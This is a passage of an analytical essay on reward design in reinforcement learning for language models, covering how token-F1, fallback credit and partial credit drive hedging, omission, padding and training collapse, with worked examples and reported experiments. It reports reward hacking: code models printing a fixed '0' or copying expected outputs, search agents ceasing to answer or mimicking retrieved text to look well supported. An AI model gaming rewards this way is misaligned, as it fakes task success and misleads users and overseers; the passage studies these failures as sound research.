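Token-F1, the word-overlap score, is a common reward for search agents. Suppose the question is where a company began, and the model assigns a probability of 50% to Paris, 30% to Lyon and 20% to other places. Answering "Paris" scores 0.50 on average. Answering "Paris Lyon" would score 0 under exact match, but if either city is right, it has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2/3. One of the two cities is right 80% of the time, so this answer scores 0.8 × 2/3, or 0.53, on average, which is more than "Paris" alone.

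Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of the two cities, with *p*₁ the larger. Naming both is better when

(2/3)(*p*₁ + *p*₂) > *p*₁

Multiplying by 3 and subtracting 2*p*₁ from both sides gives 2*p*₂ > *p*₁, so under F1 the model should hedge by adding the second city only if it is more than half as likely as the first. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, with 70% on Canberra and 25% on Sydney, Sydney falls short of that threshold and "Canberra" alone is still best. Adding a third option raises the expected score only if its probability is more than a third of the first two options' combined probability. Even if the remaining 20% were all on Marseille, adding it would lower the expected score to 0.50.

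F1 can also favour leaving something out. Suppose a model can give the month and year of a composer's birth, June 1943, with certainty but can only guess the day. "June 1943" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, for a score of 0.8. A full date with the wrong day scores 2/3. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this score for a model's answer of "June 3, 1943" when the reference was "2 June 1943". If the guessed day has probability *q* of being right, the full date scores 2/3 + *q*/3 on average, which beats 0.8 only when *q* is above 40%. The shorter answer is also more honest here, because it includes the certain part of the date and leaves out the guess.

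Wan and colleagues also found correct answers that received no reward, such as "56,000" when the reference was "56000". Such errors add noise to the reward but don't consistently favour safe answers.

A binary reward can favour hedging more strongly than F1 if its check is loose. When *ZeroSearch* (2025) trained a search model with what it called exact match, the model tended to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. A strict match would have given those answers 0, so the check presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference. Under such a check, a model asked to identify a French city could always get full credit by listing every city in France. *ZeroSearch* switched to F1 because it lowers the score for extra words.

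### How much credit a list deserves

In *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019) studied a family of rewards for lists. A list of *s* options earns *g*(*s*), an amount that depends only on the list's length, if it contains the right answer, and nothing otherwise. The table applies several of these rewards to the company example, with the last 20% now assigned to Marseille.

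| Credit if the list contains the answer | Paris | Paris, Lyon | Paris, Lyon, Marseille |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a single option, 0 for a longer list (exact match) | **0.50** | 0 | 0 |
| 1/*s* | **0.50** | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2/(1 + *s*) (F1) | 0.50 | **0.53** | 0.50 |
| 1.6/*s* − 0.6/*s*² | 0.50 | **0.52** | 0.47 |
| 2.2/*s* − 1.2/*s*² | 0.50 | **0.64** | 0.60 |
| 1 at any length (recall) | 0.50 | 0.80 | **1.00** |

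If a list of *s* options earns credit of 1/*s* when it contains the correct answer, its expected reward is the average of its options' probabilities. That average can't be higher than the largest of them, so the list never does better than the single most probable answer. Hedging raises the expected reward only when the credit is more than 1/*s*, so a developer can give partial credit without giving the model a reason to hedge.

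Mortier and colleagues considered it pointless to give credit of 1/*s* to a list of *s* answers that includes the right one, because they thought some lists deserve more. They imagined a problem with a hundred possible answers, ten of which have a probability of 10% each. Listing all ten is more informative than picking one of them at random, yet both earn 0.1 on average. In medicine, a short list of candidate diseases helps a doctor because only those diseases need further investigation.

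*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) sets the minimum credit for a list that contains the right answer at what a random guess from the list would earn on average. With two options, the guess is right half the time, so the list should earn at least 0.5. Any credit above 0.5 rewards the model for listing both options instead of guessing.

Examiners face the same problem with students who have partial knowledge. Suppose a multiple-choice test gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. With five options, a blind guess earns 0 on average. A student who can rule out three options and guesses between the other two earns 0.375 on average, so the test gives credit for partial knowledge, but any particular student gets either 1 or −0.25. A test that let students mark both remaining options could give that credit without depending on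 luck.

Some wrong answers also deserve credit because they can lead to the right action. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects crops and calls in an expert when it suspects a disease. If one expert handles all of a plant's diseases, the drone can name the wrong disease and still call the right person.

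These arguments hold when the reader can act on the list. A doctor can order tests for two diseases, but a passenger asking for a train's platform needs one number. "Paris or Lyon" also doesn't show that the model thinks Paris is more likely, which a score for stated probabilities would reveal. But every reward in the table that can favour a list favours one made up of the most probable options, so the list always includes the model's best guess. A judge that gives credit for vague prose may favour an answer that leaves it out.

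Developers can let a model list several answers and still limit padding. Puri and colleagues asked for a fixed number of different answers (three for medical diagnoses) and rewarded each correct one, so a model couldn't raise its score by adding a fourth diagnosis. Its expected reward is highest when it lists the three most probable diagnoses.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, instead counts hedges and "either/or" phrases and cuts the reward by a percentage that grows with every phrase beyond a free allowance. Longer captions get a larger allowance, because the aim is to discourage systematic hedging rather than occasional doubt. The size of the cut needed depends on how probable the model thinks each answer is. For the company example under F1, cutting the score of "Paris Lyon" by a little over 6% would make "Paris" the better answer, but if the two cities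 had a probability of 40% each, the cut would have to be more than 25%. A fixed discount will therefore be too weak for some questions or will suppress reasonable doubt on others. Counting listed phrases also misses answers that are vague without using any of them.

### Leaving out and padding in long answers

A long answer contains many claims, and the model can choose which to include. Suppose a user asks for three facts about a scientist, and the model has three claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5 of being correct. Suppose also that the claims are independent, so whether one is correct doesn't affect the probability that the others are. The table shows the expected reward for stating the most certain claim, the two most certain, or all three.

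| Reward | One claim | Two claims | Three claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stated claims that are correct | **0.95** | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 1 if no stated claim is false, otherwise 0 | **0.95** | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 if all three facts are present and correct, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.33** |
| Share of the three facts covered correctly | 0.32 | 0.55 | **0.72** |
| +1 for each correct claim, −2 for each false one | 0.85 | **0.95** | 0.45 |

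Rewarding the share of correct claims favours answers with only one claim. A second claim could raise the average only if it were more certain than the first, and the model has already stated its most certain claim. The problem gets worse when the model has more claims to choose from, because the most certain one may be as general as "She was a scientist", which is true of every scientist.

A binary reward for making no false claims favours the same one-claim answer, so partial credit is not the cause of this omission. Both rewards are at fault because neither counts what is missing. Stating all three claims lowers the expected reward from 0.95 to 0.33 under the binary reward, but only to 0.72 under partial credit. Taken literally, the binary reward would even give an empty answer the full reward of 1.

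A binary reward that requires all three facts has the opposite effect. An incomplete answer is certain to fail, so the best answer states all three claims, even though its expected reward is only 0.33. An all-or-nothing reward therefore encourages caution if it only requires everything the model said to be correct, but encourages guessing if it also requires everything the user asked for.

Rewarding coverage without penalising errors also favours stating everything, because a guess might earn a point and loses none if it is wrong. If the grader gives a point for each correct claim and sets no limit on the number of claims, a model can keep raising its score by adding guesses and trivial truths.

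Penalties for false claims bring back the confidence threshold, which now applies to each claim separately. With a penalty of 2, the model should state a claim only if it is more than two thirds sure, so it includes the claim with confidence 0.7 and drops the one with 0.5. This is the right choice for a user who minds errors twice as much as they value correct facts. But even this reward favours padding with trivial claims, since "She was a scientist" is almost certain to earn another point. To prevent that, a grader has to judge whether each claim is worth making as well as whether it is true.

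## Why training can settle on a mediocre answer

The calculations so far assumed a model that always gives the response with the highest expected reward, but training may not produce such a model. Each update strengthens a response in proportion to how often the policy already gives it, so a common response with a decent reward can crowd out a rare one with a better reward. Several experiments have produced policies that get stuck this way. Some of those policies no longer get stuck when researchers change the training method but keep the same reward, so partial credit is only part of the cause.

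### How a common answer outgrows a better one

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt. It stores a number for each answer, called a logit, and an answer's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its logit. If the logits are independent, so that training can change one without touching the others, each logit grows at this rate:

growth of an answer's logit = its probability × its advantage

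The table applies one update to two policies, one early in training and one that has moved further toward the middling answer.

| Stage | Answer | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Best | 1 | 1% | +1.62 | +0.016 | 1.2% |
| Early | Middling | 0.8 | 20% | +1.42 | +0.284 | 30.9% |
| Early | Bad | −1 | 79% | −0.38 | −0.300 | 68.0% |
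| Later | Best | 1 | 1% | +0.36 | +0.004 | 0.9% |
| Later | Middling | 0.8 | 90% | +0.16 | +0.144 | 92.2% |
| Later | Bad | −1 | 9% | −1.64 | −0.148 | 6.9% |

Early on, the best answer has the largest advantage, but the middling answer is 20 times as common, so the middling answer's logit grows about 17 times as fast. Both answers still gain probability because the bad one loses so much. At the later stage, the middling answer's logit grows 40 times as fast as the best answer's. The best answer's logit is still rising, but its probability falls because the probabilities must add up to 1.

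The bad answer contributes to this by keeping the average reward below 0.8, which gives the middling answer a positive advantage. Once the bad answer has almost disappeared, only the best answer has a positive advantage, and its probability starts to recover. The recovery is slow because the best answer's growth still depends on its own small probability. At the update size used in the table, going from 1% to 50% takes about 270 updates, and going from 0.1% to 50% takes about 2,500.

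Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Ordinary training needed more than 7,000 updates to escape the wrong answer. Mei and others identified this effect in 2020, and *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls it a "gravity well".

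In this simple setting, the policy does eventually move to the best answer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that after *t* updates the policy's average reward is within 5/(*tc*²) of the maximum, where *c* is the lowest probability that the best answer has had so far. If that probability never drops below 1%, a million updates guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.05. If it drops to 0.1%, the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many updates. These are worst-case figures, but few developers can train for even a small fraction of that time, so a long enough delay is as bad as never reaching the best answer.

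### How long the delay can last

Shang and colleagues compared two training runs that start from the same policy. The first gives a mediocre answer its true, mediocre reward, while the second gives it the lowest reward available. They prove that for any length of time *T*, if the best answer starts out rare enough, the first run takes at least *T* longer to get close to the maximum true reward. Wrongly giving a mediocre answer the lowest reward can therefore produce a better model sooner.

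The proof follows the steps in the table. The mediocre answer starts out far more common than the best one, so its logit grows faster and the best answer loses probability until the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The updates then become tiny, and the proof gives a lower bound on how long the policy takes to move away from the mediocre answer. In the other run, only the best answer ever has a positive advantage, so the policy moves straight toward it.

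The theorem applies to a linear softmax policy, in which each answer has a fixed list of numbers (its features) and its logit is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the weights. The features must be orthonormal, which makes the logits independent, as in the table. The theorem also assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, which are computed over every possible answer instead of a sample.

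The conditions on the starting policy are also strict. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best answer must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad answers with a combined probability between 4% and 8%. The mediocre answer must therefore start above 90%, so the theorem describes a policy that already gives the mediocre answer most of the time and comes to give it almost always. Simulations suggest the effect is much more general. With the same rewards, Shang and colleagues saw policies stall when the mediocre answer started at 50% and the best one at 5%, and the delay shrank when the best answer started at 10% or 15%.

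A rarer best answer slows training both with and without the mediocre reward, so an unlimited delay is also less dramatic than it sounds. If *p* is the best answer's starting probability, the time needed grows at least as fast as *p* to the power −14/13 with the mediocre reward, and at most as fast as 1/*p* without it. Making the best answer a million times rarer only roughly triples the ratio between these two bounds, though the real ratio may be larger.

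The theorem's most important assumption is that the logits are independent, but in a language model, making one response more likely also makes similar responses more likely. Shang and colleagues extended the theorem to cover this. If the mediocre and best answers have opposing features, the delay gets longer, and for some starting points the policy never reaches the best answer. If their features overlap enough, the mediocre answer no longer slows training, because every update toward it also makes the best answer more likely. When the overlap is very large, the result reverses, and a policy that gets no credit for the mediocre answer never learns the best one.

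Whether partial credit helps or harms may depend on how much the rewarded answer has in common with a correct one. A program that fails one test out of ten may share nearly all of its code with a correct program, so rewarding it should help the model learn to write the correct one. "I don't know" has little in common with a worked solution, so rewarding it probably won't teach the model to solve the problem.

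### Half marks for one constraint out of two

To test the idea on language models, Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 4,000 ordinary prompts, adding two writing constraints to each. The partial-credit reward gave a response 0.5 for each constraint it met, while the binary reward gave credit only for meeting both. They sampled 96 responses per prompt and used no KL penalty, so a pull back toward the original model can't explain the results.

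In one pair of constraints, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The model was initially much more likely to meet one than the other. It learned only the easier constraint with partial credit, but could learn both with the binary reward. Another pair required exactly 13 numbers and a new line for every word. The model initially met both at similar rates, and both rewards worked well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern with other pairs.

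With the binary reward, however, the model learned both constraints of the uneven pair in only about half of the runs, and neither in the rest. If a developer needs both constraints met, a 50% chance of learning both is clearly better than learning only one. If each constraint is useful by itself, the two rewards are about equal, because the model learns an average of about one constraint per run with either.

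The binary reward is unreliable here because full successes are rarely sampled. If a policy meets both constraints once in a thousand attempts, about 91% of groups of 96 responses contain no full success and so produce no update. Partial credit can still produce an update from such a group, but it favours whichever constraint is easier to meet. Once every response in a group meets exactly one constraint, they all earn 0.5 and partial credit produces no update either.

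In two more pairs, reported in the appendix, the model also started out much better at one constraint than at the other, but partial credit taught it both. The binary reward taught it both in only one of these pairs. One of the two pairs combined starting with a verb and counting from 10 to 50 in multiples of seven. Starting with a verb was also part of the pair where partial credit failed, so the outcome depends on how the two constraints interact as well as on how easy each one is.

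Shang and colleagues show that partial credit can stall training on a half-finished task, but not how often it does, because they tried many pairs and reported only the ones they considered representative. Their experiment also supports the second premise (that training reaches the safe answer and stays there) only by analogy, because a response that meets one of two constraints isn't a hedge or a generic answer.

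### A safe way out that takes over

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that gives 1 for success, 0 for an error and *c*, a number between 0 and 1, for a safe fallback. The fallback might be admitting defeat, undoing changes to a database or handing the task to another model. The aim is a model that attempts what it can do and falls back on the rest. The reward favours this because falling back has a higher expected reward than trying only when the chance of success is below *c*.

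Their simplest test is a maze on a 15 by 15 grid. A small neural network with some initial training has 50 steps to reach a goal, which is enough to solve every maze. A clear passage leads from the start to a safe square, which counts as the fallback. Hitting a wall or running out of time is an error. The researchers trained the network with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other attempts in its group.

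| Reward for the safe square | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | It stopped using the safe square and made many errors |
| 0.2 | It reached some goals but soon stopped improving, and mostly fell back |
| 0.3 or more, at every value tested | It always went to the safe square |

GRPO also collapsed to the safe square when Arora and colleagues tested it with a reward of 0.4. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random, didn't help. With most settings the network still always chose the safe square, and with the strongest bonus under RLOO it made an error every time.

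The network initially reached the goal, which had a reward of 1, in roughly 20% of its attempts. Trying for the goal gave it an average reward of about 0.2, so a safe square worth 0.4 was the better choice at its skill level then. Training taught it to choose the safe square, and after that it hardly ever tried for the goal, so it couldn't improve. A network that had learned to solve the mazes would have received the full reward each time.

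A policy that has settled on a safe answer is slow to leave it because the updates shrink. Arora and colleagues proved that when a policy produces one outcome with probability *p*, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times 1 − *p*. If the policy gives the safe answer 99.9% of the time, the gradient can be at most a thousandth of that constant. Successes could still move the policy toward the goal, but the expected update weights them by how often they happen. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) had already described this kind of saturation and noted that a policy needs a "frustratingly large amount of experience" to get out of it.

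This proof also applies to rewards without partial credit. With a binary reward, the gradient vanishes when a policy fails every time, which is how training gets stuck on hard problems. Partial credit adds another place to get stuck, the fallback, which a policy can reach easily because it takes little skill.

### Giving rare successes more weight

The remedy that Arora and colleagues proposed, GracefulRL, starts by rewriting the average reward. An attempt earns *c* for avoiding an error and another 1 − *c* if it also succeeds, so:

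average reward = (1 − *c*) × P(success) + *c* × P(no error)

GracefulRL maximizes the same expression with a logarithm around each probability:

(1 − *c*) × log P(success) + *c* × log P(no error)

Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% adds almost nothing to the average reward, but it adds as much to the logarithm as going from 40% to 80%. In each group of attempts, GracefulRL splits 1 − *c* equally among the successes and *c* equally among all the attempts that avoided an error. Here is what happens to 64 attempts when *c* is 0.4, leaving out a small smoothing constant that the researchers add:

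| Outcome | Attempts | Ordinary reward | Advantage | GracefulRL weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1 | +0.672 | 0.608 | +0.592 |
| Fallback | 50 | 0.4 | +0.072 | 0.008 | −0.008 |
| Error | 13 | 0 | −0.328 | 0 | −0.016 |

With the ordinary reward, the update makes all 50 fallbacks more likely. GracefulRL makes them slightly less likely and makes only the one success more likely.

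On the maze, GracefulRL reached the goal more often and made fewer errors than either Mei and Osband's training method or a method that kept the fallback reward below the policy's current success rate. But GracefulRL can't reward a success that never appears in the sample. When the fallback reward was 0.8, it collapsed to the safe square with 16 or 32 attempts per group and kept some successes only with 64.

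In mathematics, the fallback was to answer "I don't know". The researchers trained two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, at five values of *c* from 0 to 0.8. Each value had its own instruction in the prompt, from a request to always attempt an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model got 79.1% wrong at *c* = 0 and 8.9% wrong at *c* = 0.8, while its success rate fell by only about 3 percentage points. At *c* = 0.8 it must have declined at least 73% of the problems, so "I don't know" replaced most of its former errors. Both models also did better than models that were trained to state their confidence and abstained when it was below a chosen level.

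Ordinary training again produced models that abstained either always or almost never. With RLOO and a fallback reward of 0.4, the smaller model ended up abstaining on every training problem, while GracefulRL's version solved 21% of them and abstained on 58%. Tying the fallback reward to the success rate led both models to eventually abstain on fewer than 0.5% of problems. The larger model's abstention rate rose to about 30% before dropping suddenly around step 850, so a short training run would have looked successful.

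The caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which combines answerable and unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, the larger model's F1 score for abstaining on the right questions rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. A general-purpose model of the same size scored 0.590.

Minesweeper is harder because each move can end the game. The model played on a 6 by 6 board with six mines, and its fallback was to reach the turn limit without hitting a mine.

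| Training method | *c* | Games won | Games left unfinished (fallback) | Games lost to an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only (MaxRL) | 0 | 67.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

MaxRL maximizes the logarithm of the chance of success, so it is equivalent to GracefulRL without any credit for the fallback. Adding that credit at *c* = 0.5 raised the share of games won by 10 percentage points, which counts against the idea that rewarding safe play makes a model too cautious. Arora and colleagues suggested that careful play leads to board positions that are easier to win from. However, each GracefulRL figure comes from a single training run, and there was no gain at *c* = 0.25. RLOO, with the same credit for the fallback, never won a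 game.

### How much of the fault lies with the reward

The Minesweeper comparison is the best evidence that the optimizer (the method that turns rewards into updates) is at fault. At *c* = 0.5, RLOO's policy of always playing safe earns 0.5 per game, while GracefulRL's policy earns about 0.86 under the same reward. RLOO settled on the worse policy even though the reward ranked the two correctly.

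Mei and Osband also changed only the optimizer. Penalizing a bad answer frees up probability, and most of it goes to whatever answer is already common. Their method shrinks the penalties on rare bad answers and keeps the encouragement for better answers. In their three-answer example, it escaped the mediocre answer much faster than ordinary training with the same rewards. They also constructed a case where the method can get stuck because different situations share parameters, as they do in a language model. In a test with a small neural network, it still recovered faster than ordinary training.

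*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) generalises GracefulRL's objective to any graded reward. When the task was to make programs run faster, GRPO and RLOO both ended up copying the original program, which is a safe answer but no improvement. The new method found programs up to 7.7 times faster on average when the researchers took the best of 1,024 attempts. That measure favours a method designed to preserve rare good answers, so the advantage on a single attempt may be much smaller.

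The logarithms in GracefulRL's objective also change which policy is best, so it isn't purely a better optimizer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and can't improve, and the fallback earns 0.4. Always falling back would maximize the ordinary reward. GracefulRL's objective is highest when the model attempts the problem two thirds of the time, which earns only 0.2 on average. In general, when the success chance *q* is below the fallback reward *c*, the objective is highest when the model attempts the problem a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*) of the time. These extra attempts are valuable if the model is still learning, but they lower its average reward if it has reached its limit.

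On AIME, a model that answered "I don't know" to every problem would earn 0.8 at *c* = 0.8. The GracefulRL model, with 8.9% errors and at most 17.8% successes, earned no more than about 0.76. Most people would still prefer the model that solves some problems, so the fallback reward is too high for problems this hard. On the training problems at *c* = 0.4, GracefulRL's smaller model earned 0.44, slightly more than the 0.40 for constant abstention. RLOO's collapse there therefore reduced its reward very little, although it looks like a total failure when measured by problems solved.

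The constraint experiment points to the reward for a different reason. Shang and colleagues kept GRPO and the starting model the same, and switching from partial credit to a binary reward got the model past the easier constraint in about half the runs. Partial credit ranked the responses correctly, with full compliance on top, but it also made half-compliance worth learning first.

The second premise is therefore true under certain conditions. Training is most likely to settle on a safe answer if the starting model gives that answer far more often than the best one, if the safe answer earns more than a typical attempt, and if learning it doesn't help the model find a better one. Developers can change the first two conditions during training. Shang and colleagues cite work on a model that almost never fully succeeded. It did better when trained first on partial credit and then on a binary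 reward than when trained on the binary reward throughout.

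## Partial credit in code and search tasks

A program can check code and short factual answers automatically, so researchers can train the same model with a strict reward and with a graded one and compare the two. The results conflict. In one comparison, partial credit produced programs that ignored the problem, and in another, an agent trained with it stopped answering. In a third, partial credit beat exact match with every random seed. Most of the failures were shortcuts other than hedging, and there is little evidence of hedging itself.

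### Credit for programs that run

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to write programs in Lua, which is rare in training data. They used GRPO on 5,369 competition problems and sampled 32 programs for each. They trained with a binary reward, and in two other runs they also gave 0.2 to programs that finished without an error but printed a wrong answer.

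| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems solved | Held-out Codeforces problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Partial credit, run 1 | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| Partial credit, run 2 | 20.2% | 15.6% |

During training, reward from the 0.2 credit grew faster than reward from working programs. The model often described its answer as a "draft" and then wrote a program that only printed a fixed string such as "0".

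The LiveCodeBench gap is weak evidence. Two more binary runs with the same settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%, so one of the partial-credit runs falls within the normal spread. The Codeforces gap is much wider, but it depends on a single binary run, which solved about 26 of 105 problems, while the partial-credit runs solved 14 and 16. The model still learned with partial credit, since the untrained model solved only 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems.

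Printing "0" earns 0.2 every time. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability *p* and crashes or times out with probability *e* earns *p* + 0.2(1 − *p* − *e*) on average, which is more than 0.2 when *p* is greater than *e*/4. The threshold depends on *e* because printing "0" avoids the risk of a crash or timeout, while a wrong answer from a program that finishes earns 0.2 anyway. A model whose programs crash 40% of the time should therefore make an honest attempt only if it expects to succeed more than 10% of the time, and a model that never crashes has nothing to gain from printing "0".

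The program is a generic answer because it would serve equally well for any problem. It doesn't hedge, since it gives one definite output, which is nearly always wrong. The word "draft" is a hedge, but it earned no reward because the grader only ran the code.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing only the tests shown in the problem statement, and the model learned to copy the expected outputs into its program. Credit for the share of hidden tests passed should be harder to exploit in either way. Printing "0" would earn credit only on tests whose answer is 0. However, a program that always prints "YES" might still pass half the tests on a yes-or-no problem. Li and colleagues found no reliable gain from this kind of credit. The worst result for partial credit in code therefore comes from rewarding something that takes almost no skill.

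### A search agent that stopped answering

A search agent queries a search engine, reads the results and submits a short answer. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 to do this by searching a copy of Wikipedia. They used PPO, an older method related to GRPO that uses a second network to predict the reward. They compared exact match, token-F1 (the word-overlap score) and a third reward, F1+, which deducts 0.1 from F1 if the agent never searches and another 0.1 if it never answers. The table gives average scores over seven sets of test questions.

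| Training reward | 7B model, exact match | 7B model, F1 | 3B model, exact match | 3B model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training the larger model on F1 gave it a lower F1 score than training it on exact match. During the F1 runs, the agent could still find answers but submitted them less often. The share of questions it answered fell sharply, while its accuracy on the ones it did answer stayed fairly steady.

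Xu and colleagues explain this by noting that a missing answer and a wrong one both earn 0, so the policy can skip the work of answering without a penalty. But exact match also gives both 0, and it gives 0 to more answers than F1 does. Suppose 40% of an agent's answers match the reference exactly and another 20% overlap with it enough to earn 0.5 under F1. Answering then earns an average of 0.4 under exact match and 0.5 under F1, while not answering earns 0 under both. F1 therefore gives the agent more reason to answer than exact match does, and neither reward penalizes effort.

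The same paper also describes answer avoidance under exact match. An earlier experiment used exact match as the reward and prompted the agent to reason before every step. Late in training, the agent was asked when the first *Curious George* book came out. It found a passage that gave 1941 and repeated "1941" many times in its reasoning, but never submitted it. Runs that combined exact match with GRPO often collapsed too. This kind of failure can therefore happen without partial credit. Partial credit may still make the failure more likely, because with the shorter prompt and PPO, both F1 runs collapsed and neither exact-match run did, but the paper doesn't establish why.

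The penalties in F1+ give the agent a reason to answer, because a wrong answer earns 0 and giving no answer earns −0.1. They don't encourage the agent to admit ignorance, because submitting "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from partial credit, because no exact-match run had the same penalties. When Xu and colleagues trained with REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO and worked better, the choice of reward made almost no difference. Their final system, Search-R1++, combines REINFORCE with F1+, and its 7B model scored 0.442, compared with 0.437 for REINFORCE with plain exact match. The 3B model scored 0.331 with F1+ and 0.328 with exact match.

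### A small agent that did better with partial credit

Jayadas and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model. They trained it with GRPO on questions that require two to four linked facts, sampling five attempts per question. They compared three rewards, which were exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any answer in the right format. The model's average exact-match score was 0.092 before training. Its best average within the first 180 steps was 0.271 with the exact-match reward, 0.305 with F1, and 0.307 with F1 and the minimum.

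Exact match came last with all three random seeds. If the rewards were equally good, the chance of a reward chosen in advance coming last every time would be 1 in 27, and the chance of any of them doing so would be 1 in 9. The result is suggestive but far from conclusive, especially because the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions they reported results on. Training with exact match may also just be slower. One of its runs had reached only 0.249 by step 180 but climbed to 0.318 when training continued to about step 310.

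A lack of signal probably explains part of the gap. Early in training, fewer than 5% of attempts matched the reference exactly. At that rate, at least 77% of groups of five would contain no success and so produce no update under exact match. Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how often this happened, but they found that exact match produced the smallest updates with every seed.

The agents differed mainly in whether they finished. On the test questions that needed several facts, the agent trained on exact match failed to complete 22.8% of its attempts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match agent was the most accurate, at 38.6%, compared with 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the minimum. Here the strict reward led to more unanswered questions, as expected from the argument about missing and wrong answers.

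Jayadas and colleagues saw no collapse under plain F1 and couldn't say what triggers it. Their runs may have been too short, since Xu and colleagues described the first 250 steps of their training as stable and two of the three small-agent seeds stopped before that point. However, steps aren't directly comparable between the two set-ups. Jayadas and colleagues also cite the earlier *R1-Searcher* comparison, where F1 beat exact match on a 7B model, so model size alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

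The minimum of 0.1 gave credit for well-formatted wrong answers, so a rising training reward could be misleading. In the longest set of runs, F1 with the minimum reached the highest training reward of the three but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training (20.5%, against 21.9% for F1 and 21.6% for exact match).

### Whether the longer answers are hedges

F1 can favour naming two candidates over one when the second is more than half as likely as the first, so search agents trained on it might learn to hedge. Xu and colleagues found that answers during the stable early phase averaged 2.85 in length under F1 and 2.42 under exact match. If length was measured in words, the difference of 0.43 is small. Adding "or Lyon" to an answer takes two words, so even if second candidates accounted for the whole difference, only about one answer in five would contain one.

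The results for the small agent allow a better check, because Jayadas and colleagues reported both how often an answer matched the reference exactly and how often it contained the reference anywhere. An answer that passes only the looser test contains the reference plus other text.

| Training | Exact match | Contains the reference | Share of these with extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 | 0.146 | 37% |
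| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.300 | 10% |
| F1 with a minimum of 0.1 | 0.307 | 0.353 | 13% |
| F1 | 0.305 | 0.370 | 18% |

Every reward made the answers tighter than the untrained model's, but F1 had the smallest effect. The extra text could be a second candidate, as in "Paris or Lyon", or harmless detail, as in "Paris, France", and the averages can't distinguish the two. They do limit how much hedging there could be, since only 6.5% of all questions got an answer that contained the reference plus other text with F1, compared with 2.9% under exact match. These figures leave out hedges that missed the right answer. The F1 agent also gave more exactly right answers than the exact-match agent, so any hedging it learned hadn't replaced firm answers overall.

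### Paying for good habits

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent with 4 billion parameters whose training reward held at about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. F1 was only one of five parts of this reward, according to the chapter that covers the run in detail, although another chapter calls the whole reward F1. The agent also earned credit for answers whose words appeared in the passages it had retrieved, and lost credit for excessive searching, repeated queries and badly formed commands.

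The reward was the sum of these parts, so a wrong answer could still earn credit for resembling the retrieved text. By step 1,000, accuracy had dropped and the agent was making about one search per question, but it had learned to look well supported, scoring about 88% on the measure of support from its sources. This is another shortcut that doesn't involve hedging, because an answer copied from the wrong passage commits to a claim as firmly as a right one.

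To address this, Verma multiplied the other four parts by a factor that depends on F1. The factor is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1, so good habits earn no reward if the answer is entirely wrong. Verma reports that this ended the problem, and that a run without the factor survived but did worse.

The evidence for this account is limited. Verma evaluated one later checkpoint twice, with 500 questions per dataset each time, and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. The book does not resolve this 7.7-point discrepancy, which is larger than the 6.9-point fall in accuracy that the account is based on. It also gives no repeated runs for the comparison.

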